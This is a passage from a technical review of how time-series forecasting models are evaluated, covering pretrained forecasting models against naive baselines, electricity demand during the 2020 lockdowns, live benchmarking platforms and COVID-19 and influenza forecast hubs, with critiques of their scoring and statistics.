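| Moirai | 2.656 | 3.642 | 2.682 | 2.605 |
| Chronos | 5.622 | 4.342 | 2.806 | 2.852 |
| TimesFM | 5.754 | 5.057 | 3.466 | 2.667 |
| Mamba4Cast | 5.618 | 6.718 | 3.994 | 3.917 |

The linear model won less completely, since VisionTS had a lower error in five of the 12 combinations. VisionTS, a model pretrained on images, did well by almost copying the seasonal naive forecast. In the first region, the median correlation between the two sets of forecasts was 0.9992. Other models missed the daily cycle altogether, and Moirai could be erratic. Of three forecasts it made five minutes apart, the first and third were reasonable but the second was chaotic.

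The pretrained models received only about 520 five-minute steps of history, which is less than two daily cycles. They had to infer the cycle from one repetition, whereas Toner and colleagues set the naive forecast's season to one day. The test also used small early versions of the pretrained models, including the smallest Chronos. Newer models may do better, and at least one of them, *Chronos-2*, was trained on cloud computing traces from Alibaba, Microsoft's Azure and Google's Borg system.

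On public benchmarks, Chronos-2's average error is roughly a third to a half lower than that of the seasonal naive forecast. The Huawei result is consistent with that figure but shows how far a single domain can depart from a benchmark average. Running the seasonal naive forecast takes almost no compute and would have revealed the problem before deployment.

### One home's electricity use

A second test outside the public archives supports the same conclusion, but much more weakly. Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025), in *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, used the daily electricity consumption of a single home in 2023 and 2024. A single home's consumption is more irregular than that of the regions and large groups of customers on which developers usually train these models.

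SAMFormer, a Transformer with fewer than 50,000 parameters trained from scratch, had an MAE of 4.28 with 128 days of input and a 128-day horizon. TimesFM, which has over 500 million parameters and was fine-tuned, had an MAE of 4.49. SAMFormer's error varied by about 0.05 between training runs, so the 5% gap is larger than the noise from random seeds. But two years of data contain at most a few separate 128-day test periods, so the gap could still depend on which periods were tested.

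Another of their results complicates the conclusion that small dedicated models suit such data better. TiReX, a pretrained model based on a recurrent network, had a zero-shot MAE of 3.78 at the same lookback and horizon. If the tests cover the same days, TiReX beat both trained models without training on the home. Karaouli and colleagues report no naive forecast, so the errors could reflect a shift the models handled badly or a household that no model could predict well. They have also published the data, so future pretrained models may have trained on it.

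### Electricity demand in the 2020 lockdowns

The COVID-19 lockdowns changed both the level and the daily shape of electricity demand across whole countries within days. In Italy, the grid operator's average forecast error during the restrictions was about four times its usual size, according to *Analyzing the Effects of COVID-19 Pandemic on the Energy Demand* (2021). *The COVID-19 pandemic's impact on U.S. electricity demand and supply* (2020) found that day-ahead forecasts worsened in New York and Florida, but California's mean forecast error was considerably smaller in early 2020 than a year before.

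Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) give the most detailed account in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*. They trained a generalized additive model on data up to August 2019 and compared it with several alternatives. EDF, the French electricity company where they worked, relied on models of this kind, which add up separate smooth effects of temperature, time of year and recent demand. The table gives the mean absolute error as a percentage of demand.

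| Model | Sept 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 4.10 | 5.44 | 5.59 |
| Additive model | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Additive model, treating every day as a Saturday | 8.33 | 6.09 | 8.40 |
| Additive model with corrections from Italy | n/a | 4.11 | 6.09 |
| Additive model with continuous updating | 1.26 | 2.73 | 1.62 |
| Weighted combination | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

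The additive model's error more than tripled in the first month, while ARIMA's rose by a third, but the additive model was still more accurate. Ranking the models by relative degradation would have favoured ARIMA, whose errors rose little because they were already large.

During the French lockdown, the daily demand curve on weekdays moved toward that of a Saturday. The additive model used the day of the week as an input and kept predicting too much demand. The San Diego failure was the reverse, with pretrained models that lacked a calendar predicting working-day demand on a Saturday. Choosing a model by the calendar would help in San Diego but would not have helped on a Tuesday in the French lockdown.

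Treating every day as a Saturday gave poor forecasts on its own because it underestimated demand. Including it in the weighted combination still reduced the combination's error in the first month from 3.01% to 2.54%, because its errors offset those of models that overestimated demand.

The updated version multiplies each effect in the additive model by a factor and revises the factors after every observation with a Kalman filter. Obst and colleagues allowed one large jump in the factors when the lockdown began, which was fair because the government had announced the date. Because the model had only about ten factors to adjust, it could learn from a few days of data, and its error in the first month was 43% lower than the original model's.

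Italy's lockdown began a week before France's, so French forecasters could learn corrections from Italian data. Over the first two days of the French lockdown, these corrections cut the root mean squared error from 3,005 to 1,984 megawatts. By the second month, Italian demand was recovering faster than French demand, and the corrected model did worse than the uncorrected one.

Updating did not help every kind of model. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) reports that fine-tuning on new observations barely improved neural networks, random forests and support vector machines. The random forest's error was 8.20% with or without fine-tuning. These models have many more parameters than a filter with ten factors, and a few weeks of unusual data may have been too little to change them.

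Knowing when a break happened does not remove the difficulty of forecasting through it. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) tested a model that was given the exact lockdown dates, which were known only in hindsight. The dates lowered the model's average error in France, but a competing model was still more accurate.

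## Forecasts scored on data that did not yet exist

The traffic and lockdown tests used past data, so the researchers already knew what had happened when they ran their models. Live evaluation removes this hindsight by requiring forecasts to be submitted before the outcomes exist. The CDC hubs evaluate epidemic forecasts this way, and several groups have recently built similar platforms for pretrained forecasting models.

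### One round of a live test

Meyer and colleagues, who traced the overlap between pretraining corpora and benchmarks, also run a live platform for electricity data, which they describe in *TS-Arena* (2025). One of its daily rounds covers ten electricity consumption series from a German data service.

1. At 8:00 UTC, the platform sends every model the latest 1,000 quarter-hourly values of each series.
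2. Each model must upload its forecast for the next 24 hours by 8:14. The platform stores the forecasts and rejects late ones, because the next value is due at 8:15.
3. The outcomes arrive over the following day.
4. When the last outcome is in, the platform computes the MASE of every stored forecast.
5. It then compares the models in pairs, using only the rounds that both entered.

The last step is necessary because models join at different times. Suppose model A joined in January and has an average MASE of 0.80, while model B joined in June and has an average of 0.70. If the winter rounds were hard and A's average since June is 0.65, A is still the better model on the dates they share.

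A live test also produces data vintages. TS-Arena keeps every version of a value, so a researcher can later see what a model received, even if the grid operator has since corrected the figures.

### Which parts of the gap it removes

Live evaluation eliminates leakage, one of the three parts of the gap between a published score and the error in use, because no one can train on a value that does not yet exist. It also prevents developers from tuning a model on the test data of the round they are entering. They can still study past rounds and submit a new version, and part of the leader's margin in a long ranking is still due to luck. But the live score of a single model chosen in advance has no selection bias.

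Live evaluation tests a model only on the distribution shifts that happen to occur while the test runs, and the score doesn't separate the effect of those shifts from the ordinary difficulty of forecasting those weeks.

### A year of electricity data

TS-Arena covers 186 energy series in 14 daily challenges. Its main published results come from a backtest in which the researchers replayed 2025 and included each pretrained model only after its release date. This keeps the test data out of the models' training, but it is weaker than a live test because the researchers computed the forecasts after the outcomes were known.

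The platform rated the models with Elo scores, which come from chess. A lead of 100 points means the higher-rated model should win about 64% of rounds.

| Model | Joined in 2025 | Rounds | Elo | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | October | 1,488 | **1289** | 0.732 |
| TiRex | May | 3,319 | 1270 | **0.682** |
| Moirai-2.0 | November | 1,150 | 1263 | 0.767 |
| Chronos-Bolt, base size | January | 5,090 | 1214 | 0.723 |
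| Seasonal naive | January | 5,105 | 922 | 0.975 |

Chronos-2 is expected to beat the seasonal naive forecast in about 89% of rounds, but Moirai-2.0 in only 54%. Most of the pretrained models were clearly better than the simple baselines, but both sizes of VisionTS++ rated below the seasonal naive forecast.

Average MASE can mislead when models are scored over different dates. Chronos-2 has a higher average error than the older Chronos-Bolt, although it rates higher in direct comparisons. Its average covers only the last eleven weeks of the year, which were probably harder to forecast. TS-Arena interprets TiRex's low MASE as a sign of steadier accuracy, but part of the reason may be that TiRex joined in May and was not scored on earlier dates.

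The published 95% intervals for the Elo ratings span about 160 to 230 points for these models, so the leaders' intervals overlap. But the team computed them by replaying the same rounds in 500 random orders, so they reflect how much a rating depends on the order of the rounds and leave out the chance variation in which rounds took place. Intervals that included this variation should narrow as a model completes more rounds, but Chronos-Bolt's interval after 5,090 rounds is as wide as Moirai-2.0's after 1,150. TS-Arena has since adopted a score based on the ratio of two models' errors on each series, and it now shows each rank with the range of ranks the intervals allow.

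### Activity on GitHub

*Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026) forecasts activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It counts new issues, proposed code changes, code uploads and new stars for 400 of the most popular projects, by the hour, day, week and month. Rounds of forecasts are one full horizon apart, so their targets don't overlap. The paper leaves out the latest round because its outcomes may still be incomplete.

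In results up to 12 February 2026, the four pretrained models ranked above all seven baselines and classical methods. Garza and colleagues divided each model's error by the error of a forecast that always predicts zero. On MASE, the median ratio was 0.61 for TimesFM-2.5, 0.76 to 0.79 for the other pretrained models, and 1.27 for the seasonal naive forecast.

The forecast ranges did much worse. Garza and colleagues scored them with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is closely related to the WIS and equals the absolute error when a forecast is a single number. The median ratio was 1.06 for TimesFM-2.5 and above 2 for every other model, so in a typical comparison, predicting zero with complete certainty beat all of them. Many of these series probably spend long stretches at or near zero, which makes that forecast hard to beat.

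These results are also very early. The hourly test began on 8 February, so it covered about four days, and the daily and weekly tests had been running for less than six weeks. The monthly test starts from 1 October 2025, before the release of Chronos-2 and Moirai-2.0, so those models' forecasts for that month can't have been live.

### A reversed ranking

Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared eight pretrained and four classical models on live data from 1 June to 1 July 2026. Their benchmark, *LiveHouse-TS*, has 17 public datasets from 11 domains, and the comparison used the ten with uninterrupted data. They conclude that pretrained models forecast new data well without further training. One of them, TimesFM-2.5, had a lower RMSE than the best of the four classical methods on eight of the ten datasets.

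The pretrained models ranked very differently in the live test than on static benchmarks. Chronos-2 ranked first by CRPS on GIFT-Eval, *fev-bench* and TIME, followed by TiRex and TimesFM-2.5. In the live test, Moirai-2.0 led with an average CRPS rank of 2.3 out of 12, while Chronos-2 averaged 7.3 and TimesFM-2.5 9.2.

Wen and colleagues attribute the reversal to robustness under drift, which they measure in two ways. Stability is the standard deviation of a model's error over $T$ periods, such as days. Its square is

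$$\frac{(s_1-\bar s)^2+(s_2-\bar s)^2+\dots+(s_T-\bar s)^2}{T-1},$$

where $s_t$ is the error in period $t$ and $\bar s$ is the average. Lower is better, but a low value does not imply accuracy. A model with an error of 5 every day has a perfect stability of 0, while one with errors of 1 and 3 on alternate days scores worse despite being more accurate every day.

Improvement measures whether forecasts for the same target get better as the date approaches. If a model makes $K$ successive forecasts with errors $s_1,\dots,s_K$, then

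$$\tau=\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\operatorname{sign}(s_j-s_i).$$

If four successive forecasts of Friday's temperature have errors of 8, 6, 7 and 3, the error falls in five of the six pairs and rises in one, so $\tau=(1-5)/6\approx-0.67$. A value of −1 means every new forecast was better than the one before. But the published values come from the errors of successive test windows, so they may partly reflect whether June became easier to forecast.

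Moirai-2.0 had the best average rank on both stability and improvement. Its average rank for stability was 2.4, compared with 5.3 for TimesFM-2.5 and 6.9 for Chronos-2, which placed fifth and seventh among the eight pretrained models. On improvement, TimesFM-2.5 and Chronos-2 ranked below all four classical methods.

### Signs that the models faced different tests

The detailed results cast doubt on this explanation. The table gives the percentage error and CRPS for forecasts of the hourly Bitcoin price, and the stability of forecasts of temperatures at San Francisco airport.

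| Model | Bitcoin, percentage error | Bitcoin, CRPS | Temperature, stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-2.0 | 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.74 |
| TabPFN-TS | 1.0 | 0.010 | 0.70 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 1.1 | 0.010 | 0.98 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.0 | 0.112 | 27.05 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 1.0 | 0.136 | 27.19 |
| TiRex | 1.0 | 0.118 | 27.45 |
| Moving average | 1.4 | 0.107 | 26.02 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.5 | 0.100 | 25.67 |

Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS had the same percentage error, but Chronos-2's CRPS was eleven times higher. A single-number forecast has a CRPS equal to its absolute error, so for this gap to be real, Chronos-2's ranges would have to be far worse than no range at all. The two groups of models were more likely scored on different scales, since the CRPS for the first three models in the table is almost exactly the percentage error divided by 100.

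The stability column also suggests that the models were tested on different dates. Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5, TiRex and all four classical methods have values between 25 and 28, although they work in very different ways. They probably all made very bad forecasts on a few dates, perhaps around a faulty temperature reading, that were not in the other five models' tests. The improvement scores on the Wikipedia series are consistent with this. Those five models score exactly 1, −1, 1, ⅓ and 0, which four forecasts can produce, while Chronos-2's 0.704 requires more than four.

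Wen and colleagues also describe a fairer method, which compares two models only if they share at least 30 test windows, five datasets and seven days. Under this method, Chronos-2 ranked first overall with a win rate of 0.671, followed by TiRex with 0.668 and TimesFM-2.5 with 0.609. Chronos-2 also came first on CRPS alone, with 0.634 against 0.546 for Moirai-2.0. This order at the top is close to that on the static benchmarks, so most of the reported reversal probably came from the scoring.

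### Ranking changes and chance

Even if the first ranking had used the same windows and scales for every model, ten datasets would be too few to separate most of them. The Nemenyi test, a standard way to compare every pair of models by average rank, requires a difference of

$$q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}=3.27\sqrt{\frac{12\times13}{6\times10}}\approx5.3$$

for $k=12$ models on $N=10$ datasets at the 5% level, where $q$ is a constant that depends on the number of models. On CRPS, Moirai-2.0's lead of 6.9 places over TimesFM-2.5 passes this test, but its lead of 5.0 over Chronos-2 does not. Neither of its leads on stability passes.

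The test is conservative, but it assumes that the datasets are independent, and two of the ten are air temperatures in Shanghai. Nearly all of the datasets contain only one series, such as readings from one tide gauge or one river gauge, or the page views of one Wikipedia article.

Wen and colleagues also report that the lead on CRPS alternated among Chronos-2, TiRex, TimesFM-2.5 and TabPFN-TS over four consecutive weeks from the end of June. They see this as evidence that no model stays ahead as the data change, but luck alone would usually produce such changes in the lead. If the four models were equally good and the weeks were independent, the chance that the same model would lead in all four weeks is 1 in 64. They acknowledge that their rankings do not establish statistical significance.

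A separate preview, FUTURE-TS's *Future-only ranking*, scores 47 models on data from after each model was frozen. It puts Moirai-2.0, Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 in the same tier, and their scores of 0.186, 0.185 and 0.177 are not statistically separable. Shchur and colleagues criticised earlier static benchmarks because readers could not tell real improvements from random variation, and the same caution applies to live rankings.

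### A hold-out and a prospective log

A post-release hold-out uses data recorded after a model came out, but the researcher makes the forecasts after the outcomes are known. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran this kind of test. Nicolaysen (2026), in *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines*, keeps such a hold-out separate from a true prospective log. He preregistered the study, fixing and timestamping its design and analysis code before running any pretrained model.

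In a three-part study, Nicolaysen compared Chronos-2 and two sizes of Timestral, which Mistral AI released on 15 October 2026, with a seasonal ARIMA model and a model built from decision trees. The models had to forecast the carbon intensity of electricity, in grams of CO₂ equivalent per kilowatt-hour, over the next 96 hours in nine price zones of Norway and Sweden.

| Part | Forecast origins | Result |
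|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | 361 days in 2025 | Pretrained models' percentage error lower by 0.95 to 1.35 points |
| Post-release hold-out | 14 days from 16 October 2026 | Lower by 0.73 to 1.33 points, "not determined" |
| Prospective log | Daily from registration | Not yet analysed |

The retrospective test is large enough to show a clear advantage, but the models may have trained on data from 2025. The hold-out rules this out but has little statistical power. Before running the models, Nicolaysen calculated the smallest difference that a test with $n$ origins would detect 80% of the time:

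$$\mathrm{MDE}=\frac{t_{0.975}+t_{0.80}}{c_n}\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n}}.$$

Here $\sigma^2=7.65$ is the variance of the daily difference between the two baselines, adjusted for overlapping horizons. The $t$ terms are quantiles of Student's distribution, and $c_n$ is a small-sample correction. For 14 origins, the result is $(2.16+0.87)/0.749\times\sqrt{7.65/14}\approx2.99$ points. All six differences in the hold-out were smaller than this, so under his own rule he reported them as undetermined, although four had p-values below 0.05.

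The pretrained models' advantage over the tree-based model varied much less from day to day than the formula assumed, but this is weak evidence that the rule is too strict. With 96-hour horizons, 14 daily forecasts contain only about four separate periods, too few to estimate that variation reliably. By the same formula, detecting a difference of one point would take 69 daily forecasts, or about ten weeks.

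Nicolaysen also compared the two tests. If the models had benefited from training on the 2025 data, their advantage should have shrunk on the hold-out. It changed by between −0.08 and 0.39 points, and no change passed his threshold for possible contamination. This is mild evidence against a large leak. The check could easily miss a small one, and any real change in the electricity system between the two periods would also affect the result.

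Fresh data can also be uninformative. In one Norwegian zone, the computed carbon intensity stayed at exactly 24 grams throughout the hold-out, so every method except the tree-based one had an error of zero. In another, more than half of the hourly values were missing and had been filled in, so the models were partly forecasting values produced by the filling rule.

Every day, the prospective log stores new timestamped forecasts from all the models a few hours after each origin, when most of the 96 outcomes are still unknown. If a day's run fails, Nicolaysen records the gap and does not fill it in later.

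### Waiting for a rare event

Live tests have so far been too short to provide much evidence about structural breaks. A test must run for six years to have a 95% chance of including a disruption that happens about once every two years. Developers replace their models much faster than that. Google released TimesFM-2.5 in September 2025 and TimesFM 3.0 less than a year later.

Long horizons add to the wait, since 20 separate windows of 720 hours take 20 months to collect. Testing many unrelated series at once helps more than adding similar ones, because at least one of them is then disrupted more often. A platform that covers several sectors can do this better than one that covers a single sector.

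Live platforms depend on data that anyone can download frequently, which limits the series they can test. TS-Arena contains only energy data, *Impermanent* only GitHub activity, and seven of the ten datasets behind the main LiveHouse-TS results are weather, air or water measurements. TS-Arena also excludes power generation from coal and gas. These plants may stand idle for weeks and then start suddenly, which TS-Arena considers unfair to models that receive only past values. The exclusion is reasonable for comparing such models, but it removes some of the most abrupt changes from the test.

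Results from one domain may not carry over to another. In *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (2026), a preregistered study, none of five pretrained models beat a forecast of no change for short-term returns on two US stock index futures. The models could partly recover predictable patterns planted in the data, so they probably failed because there was little to predict in the returns.

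Developers who don't want to wait can use TS-Arena's *Backtesting Archive*, which publishes past rounds every quarter with the inputs, outcomes and stored forecasts. Anyone using it must end their training data before the test period and state that the results are self-reported. Once published, though, these rounds become a static test set that later models may have trained on.

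## How epidemic forecasters do when an outbreak changes course

Epidemic forecasting has a long real-time record that spans several structural breaks, and the newer live platforms do not. In April 2020, the CDC and a University of Massachusetts laboratory set up the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Lockdowns, vaccines and new variants kept changing the epidemic while the Hub's teams submitted forecasts.

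### Why epidemics are a hard case

Infections multiply, so a small change in growth soon makes a large difference to the counts. Suppose weekly cases rise from 100 to 150 to 225, growing by half each week. If that continues, there will be about 1,140 cases four weeks later. If people start avoiding one another and cases shrink by a fifth each week instead, there will be about 92. Both futures begin with the same three counts. Instance normalization doesn't help, because the dynamics have changed as well as the level.

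Behaviour and policy respond to the epidemic. People stay at home and governments close schools when cases rise, and a published forecast can prompt a reaction that makes it wrong. Few models allow for this. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 26 case models, only three of which assumed that social distancing and similar behaviour would change during the forecast period. A new variant can also spread faster or evade immunity, so that patterns from earlier waves no longer apply.

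Reported case counts can change even when the epidemic does not. If half of all infections are reported and home testing cuts that share to a fifth, reported cases fall by 60% with no change in infections.

Forecasters also have few past waves to learn from. A country has about one influenza season a year, and by the end of 2021 the United States had been through only a handful of COVID-19 waves. Data from 50 states add less than they seem to, because neighbouring states often go through the same wave at nearly the same time.

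### 9.7 million case forecasts

Lopez and colleagues scored forecasts of weekly COVID-19 cases, one to four weeks ahead, that teams submitted between July 2020 and December 2021. They started with almost 15 million forecasts from 67 teams and kept the 9.7 million from teams that covered enough places and weeks. About 97% of these were for individual counties. The 9.7 million forecasts all cover the same 73 weeks, which included only about four waves.

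The reference was the hub's baseline model. Its median forecast repeats the latest week's count, and its ranges come from the size of that forecast's past errors. On relative WIS, 7 of 22 teams beat this baseline for states and territories, and 11 did for the whole country. These counts don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that most case forecasts outperformed a naive baseline.

The prediction intervals were too narrow. No team's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at any geographical level. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the 95% intervals contained fewer than half of outcomes. In November 2020, this was true even of the hub ensemble's forecasts for the following week.

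CDC stopped publishing the case forecasts in December 2021, as Omicron spread. The ensemble's last published set had its highest (worst) weighted interval score of the period, and in most places reported cases fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon. By then the ensemble had failed at the start of successive waves, when hospitals most need a warning.

Microsoft-DeepSTIA, a deep-learning model, was one of six entries that beat the baseline at both the state and national levels. LNQ-ens1 did best on most measures. It combined three machine-learning models, using weights that its team set by hand each week, and was the only entry whose 95% intervals contained at least 90% of outcomes at every level. But it stopped submitting in June 2021, so its scores don't cover the Delta or Omicron waves. Relative WIS partly adjusts for missing weeks by comparing models on the forecasts they share,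 but the coverage figures have no such adjustment.

### Scoring each phase of an epidemic

To see when forecasts failed, Lopez and colleagues sorted each state's weeks by the effective reproduction number $R_t$, using published estimates and their uncertainty. $R_t$ is the average number of people whom each infected person goes on to infect at time $t$. Cases grow when $R_t$ is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1.

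1. A week counts as increasing if $R_t$ has a 90% probability of being above 1, and as decreasing if it has a 90% probability of being below 1.
2. Unclear weeks between two increasing periods also count as increasing, and those between two decreasing periods as decreasing.
3. Weeks between an increasing and a decreasing period are a peak. Weeks between a decreasing and an increasing period are a nadir, or low point.

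They could not simply average the WIS in each phase, because the score rises with the number of cases and would make every large wave look badly forecast. Instead they fitted a regression for each team:

$$s_{t,l,h}=\beta_0+\alpha_{p(t,l)}+\gamma_h+f(c_{t,l})+\varepsilon_{t,l,h}.$$

Here $s$ is the standardised logarithm of the WIS for week $t$, place $l$ and horizon $h$, $\alpha$ is the effect of the phase, $\gamma$ is the effect of the horizon, and $f$ is a smooth curve that adjusts for the number of cases $c$. Most teams scored worse in increasing and decreasing phases than at peaks and nadirs. Leaving out weeks with counts that states later revised hardly changed the results.

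This comparison makes the teams' forecasts in growth phases look somewhat worse than they were. Lopez and colleagues divided each team's score in a phase by the baseline's average score over all phases. Growth is harder for every method to forecast, including the baseline, so a team could have a ratio above 1 in growth phases and still have beaten the baseline there.

The baseline predicts no change, yet it beat most teams while cases were rising or falling, because its ranges were wider. Suppose cases rise from 100 last week to 150 this week. The baseline's 95% interval runs from 40 to 160, while a rival correctly forecasts a rise but gives an interval from 105 to 125. The baseline's interval score is 120, the width of its interval. The rival's overconfident interval gets a much worse score of 1,020, which is 20 for its width plus 40 × 25 for missing by 25 cases.

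The teams often missed the direction as well. Lopez and colleagues classed a forecast as increasing if its whole 50% interval lay above the last known count. These forecasts were most common for peak weeks, when growth was already ending. Many forecasters had recognised the rise late and then extended it too far.

Like the transitions in the traffic study, these phases are known only in hindsight. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, warn that scoring only turning points may reward models that regularly predict extreme changes. If cases stay at 100 for nine weeks and jump to 200 in the tenth, a forecaster who always predicts 200 has no error in the week of the jump, while one who always predicts 100 is wrong by 100. Over all ten weeks, however, the first forecaster's average error is 90 and the second's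 is 10. A phase score is therefore useful only alongside the score for the whole period.

### Why death forecasts did better

Forecasts of COVID-19 deaths were much better. Cramer and colleagues evaluated 28 models over 79 weeks from April 2020 to October 2021, and 18 of them beat the baseline. The table shows some of these models and the share of outcomes that fell inside their prediction intervals.

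| Model | Approach | Relative WIS | Inside 50% interval | Inside 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | Combines the submitted forecasts | **0.61** | 53% | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | Mechanistic, with Bayesian statistics | 0.63 | 56% | 93% |
| GT-DeepCOVID | Deep learning | 0.75 | 41% | 84% |
| MOBS-GLEAM | Mechanistic simulation | 0.77 | 37% | 71% |
| DeepGLEAM | The same simulation with a neural network | 0.83 | 70% | 91% |
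| Baseline | Repeats the last week | 1.00 | 51% | 88% |

GT-DeepCOVID, from Georgia Tech, tied for fifth among the individual models. It was also one of only four models that beat the baseline both one and four weeks ahead in at least three of the four pandemic periods Cramer and colleagues defined. Deep learning could therefore compete in real time, though it didn't lead. DeepGLEAM had the same relative MAE as the simulation alone, 0.78, but scored worse, probably because its 50% intervals were too wide and contained 70% of outcomes.

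Deaths are easier to forecast because they follow cases by several weeks. Almost all the death models used reported cases as an input, so much of the next month's change in deaths was already visible in their data. Case forecasters have no such early signal. The record of death forecasts also ends before Omicron, when case forecasts were least accurate. Omicron can't explain the whole difference, though, since case forecasts had already failed in the winter of 2020.

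Death forecasts still lagged behind turning points. In four regional waves that Cramer and colleagues examined separately, models generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained less than 80% of outcomes in North Dakota and Florida. In Louisiana and Michigan they contained at least 95%, but only because they were very wide. The ensemble's worst forecasts four weeks ahead came in early December 2020, when 15 of 26 other models did better. It was still the only model that beat the baseline in every location over the whole period, because its forecasts were rarely among the worst.

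### Influenza seasons

CDC has run its flu forecasting challenge, FluSight, since the 2013/14 season. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten seasons of submissions from statistical, mechanistic, machine-learning and hybrid models. Teams forecast doctor visits for influenza-like illness until 2019/20 and hospital admissions from 2021/22, so the record is not one continuous test.

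The change of target may have contributed to a weak first season. According to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in the first season with the new target, and 12 of 18 did in the second. The teams had more admissions data by then, but the mix of teams and the shape of the season had also changed.

Flu returns every winter in a roughly similar form, yet forecast errors still cluster around the peak. In 2023–24, nine models, including the ensemble, had 95% intervals that contained more than 90% of outcomes over the season. The share of outcomes inside the intervals was lowest on 30 December 2023, when hospital admissions peaked, according to CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*.

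A deep-learning model's rank can change greatly between seasons. Influpaint, the model in *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026), is a diffusion model, a type of neural network best known for generating images. It forecasts the rest of a flu season much as an image model fills in a missing part of a picture. In 2023–24, it ranked 24th of 27 models on WIS, and its 90% intervals contained only 72% of outcomes. In 2024–25, after changes to the algorithm and training data, it ranked first of 36.

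However, Influpaint's average WIS was 61.9 in the season when it ranked 24th and 97.9 in the season when it ranked first. The second season was much harder to forecast in absolute terms, so comparing the two scores would make an improved model look worse. On relative WIS, it ranked only 11th in 2024–25, with 0.71. Models had to submit only 70% of the weekly forecasts to be ranked, so their average WIS may cover different weeks.

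Forecasts from more countries would cover more waves. RespiCast, a European hub for respiratory diseases, collects forecasts across many countries each winter, although waves in neighbouring countries are related.

### Three benchmarks from 2026

Real-time hubs show how whole systems performed, but it is hard to tell which methods worked because teams change their models during the season and describe them only briefly. Three benchmarks from 2026 test many methods on past epidemics under fixed rules, but their conclusions about deep learning differ widely.

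In *SPATIALEPIBENCH*, Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026) compared 11 networks that use data from neighbouring regions with DLinear, ARIMA and a forecast that repeats the last value. The theory behind these networks is that an outbreak next door gives early warning. They used 11 datasets, ten from the COVID-19 period and one on influenza-like illness. Every eight time steps, they retrained each model from scratch on the latest 100 observations, then forecast from the next eight origins at horizons from one day to four weeks.

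Each method was more accurate than repeating the last observed value in fewer than half of its forecasts. On weekly flu data, all the methods did worse than this baseline one week ahead, and a few did slightly better four weeks ahead. Lyu and colleagues then scored only the periods when an outbreak was growing, when repeating the last value should do badly. Almost no method beat the baseline there either, and some networks' errors relative to the baseline were up to 12% higher than over the whole record. The models forecast far too few cases during outbreaks and slightly too many at other times. In one COVID-19 outbreak in Missouri, several models predicted only small increases, and others did not predict the outbreak until near its end.

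Adding knowledge about epidemics helped some models. Lyu and colleagues tried calendar inputs, training that ignored zeros and outliers, and extra training terms based on equations for how infections spread. The first two sometimes cut the root mean squared error by more than 20%, but an arbitrarily chosen addition more often made a model worse. The best combination for each model and dataset cut the error by an average of 9%, which was not enough for most models to beat a forecast that repeats the last value. The 9% is optimistic because a forecaster would not know the best combination in advance.

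The researchers also gave an AI agent 24 hours to improve a simple network and told it to use data from neighbouring regions. On six of the 11 datasets, the agent's final model beat a forecast that repeats the last observed value, but removing the parts that used neighbouring regions often improved the model. This suggests that shared borders are a poor guide to how infections spread.

In *IDOBE*, Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026) divided more than a century of disease records into 10,799 outbreaks of 13 diseases, including smallpox, measles, polio and COVID-19. They smoothed each series and split it at the low points between waves. They kept waves of 8 to 52 weeks and added four weeks of data at each end. Eleven models then forecast one to four weeks ahead as each outbreak unfolded. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the outcome.

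| Model | Type | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | Transformer | **49.5** | 72.8 |
| N-HiTS | Feedforward network | 53.7 | 73.5 |
| Exponential smoothing | Classical | 56.1 | 99.9 |
| Plain feedforward network | Feedforward network | 65.3 | **68.1** |
| ARIMA | Classical | 67.1 | 166.2 |
| LSTM | Recurrent network | 68.2 | 82.1 |
| Informer | Transformer | 87.3 | 92.1 |

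Exponential smoothing was best before the peak and the Temporal Fusion Transformer after it. The percentage error may exaggerate the networks' lead. A forecast that is too low can be off by at most 100%, but the error has no limit when a forecast is too high, so a method that extends growth past the peak can have a very large error. A forecast of zero every week would score exactly 100%, about the same as exponential smoothing four weeks ahead.

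In the same study, Adiga and colleagues divided the WIS values by the outcome, and the results are hard to interpret. The Temporal Fusion Transformer scores 3.3 over all horizons, while its percentage error is 61%, or 0.61. Unless the calculation is faulty, its ranges would have to be far worse than giving no range, as with the Bitcoin scores in the live test. The printed formula omits a factor that normally scales the penalty for a miss, which would inflate the scores if the code omits it too.

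In *EpiCastBench*, Panja, Li and colleagues (2026) compared 15 models on 40 datasets covering eight diseases, including dengue, Zika and tuberculosis. The two pretrained models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, had the lowest median errors at all horizons. At the longest horizon, up to 30 days for daily data, TimesFM had an average rank of 2.21 out of 15. Random forests and other simpler machine-learning methods came closest, especially at short horizons, and sometimes beat the pretrained models on small datasets with many zeros. The last-value forecast had the highest median error throughout.

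### Why the benchmarks disagree

The results conflict less than they first appear to, because the networks had very different amounts to learn from.

| | Lyu and colleagues | Adiga and colleagues | Panja and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
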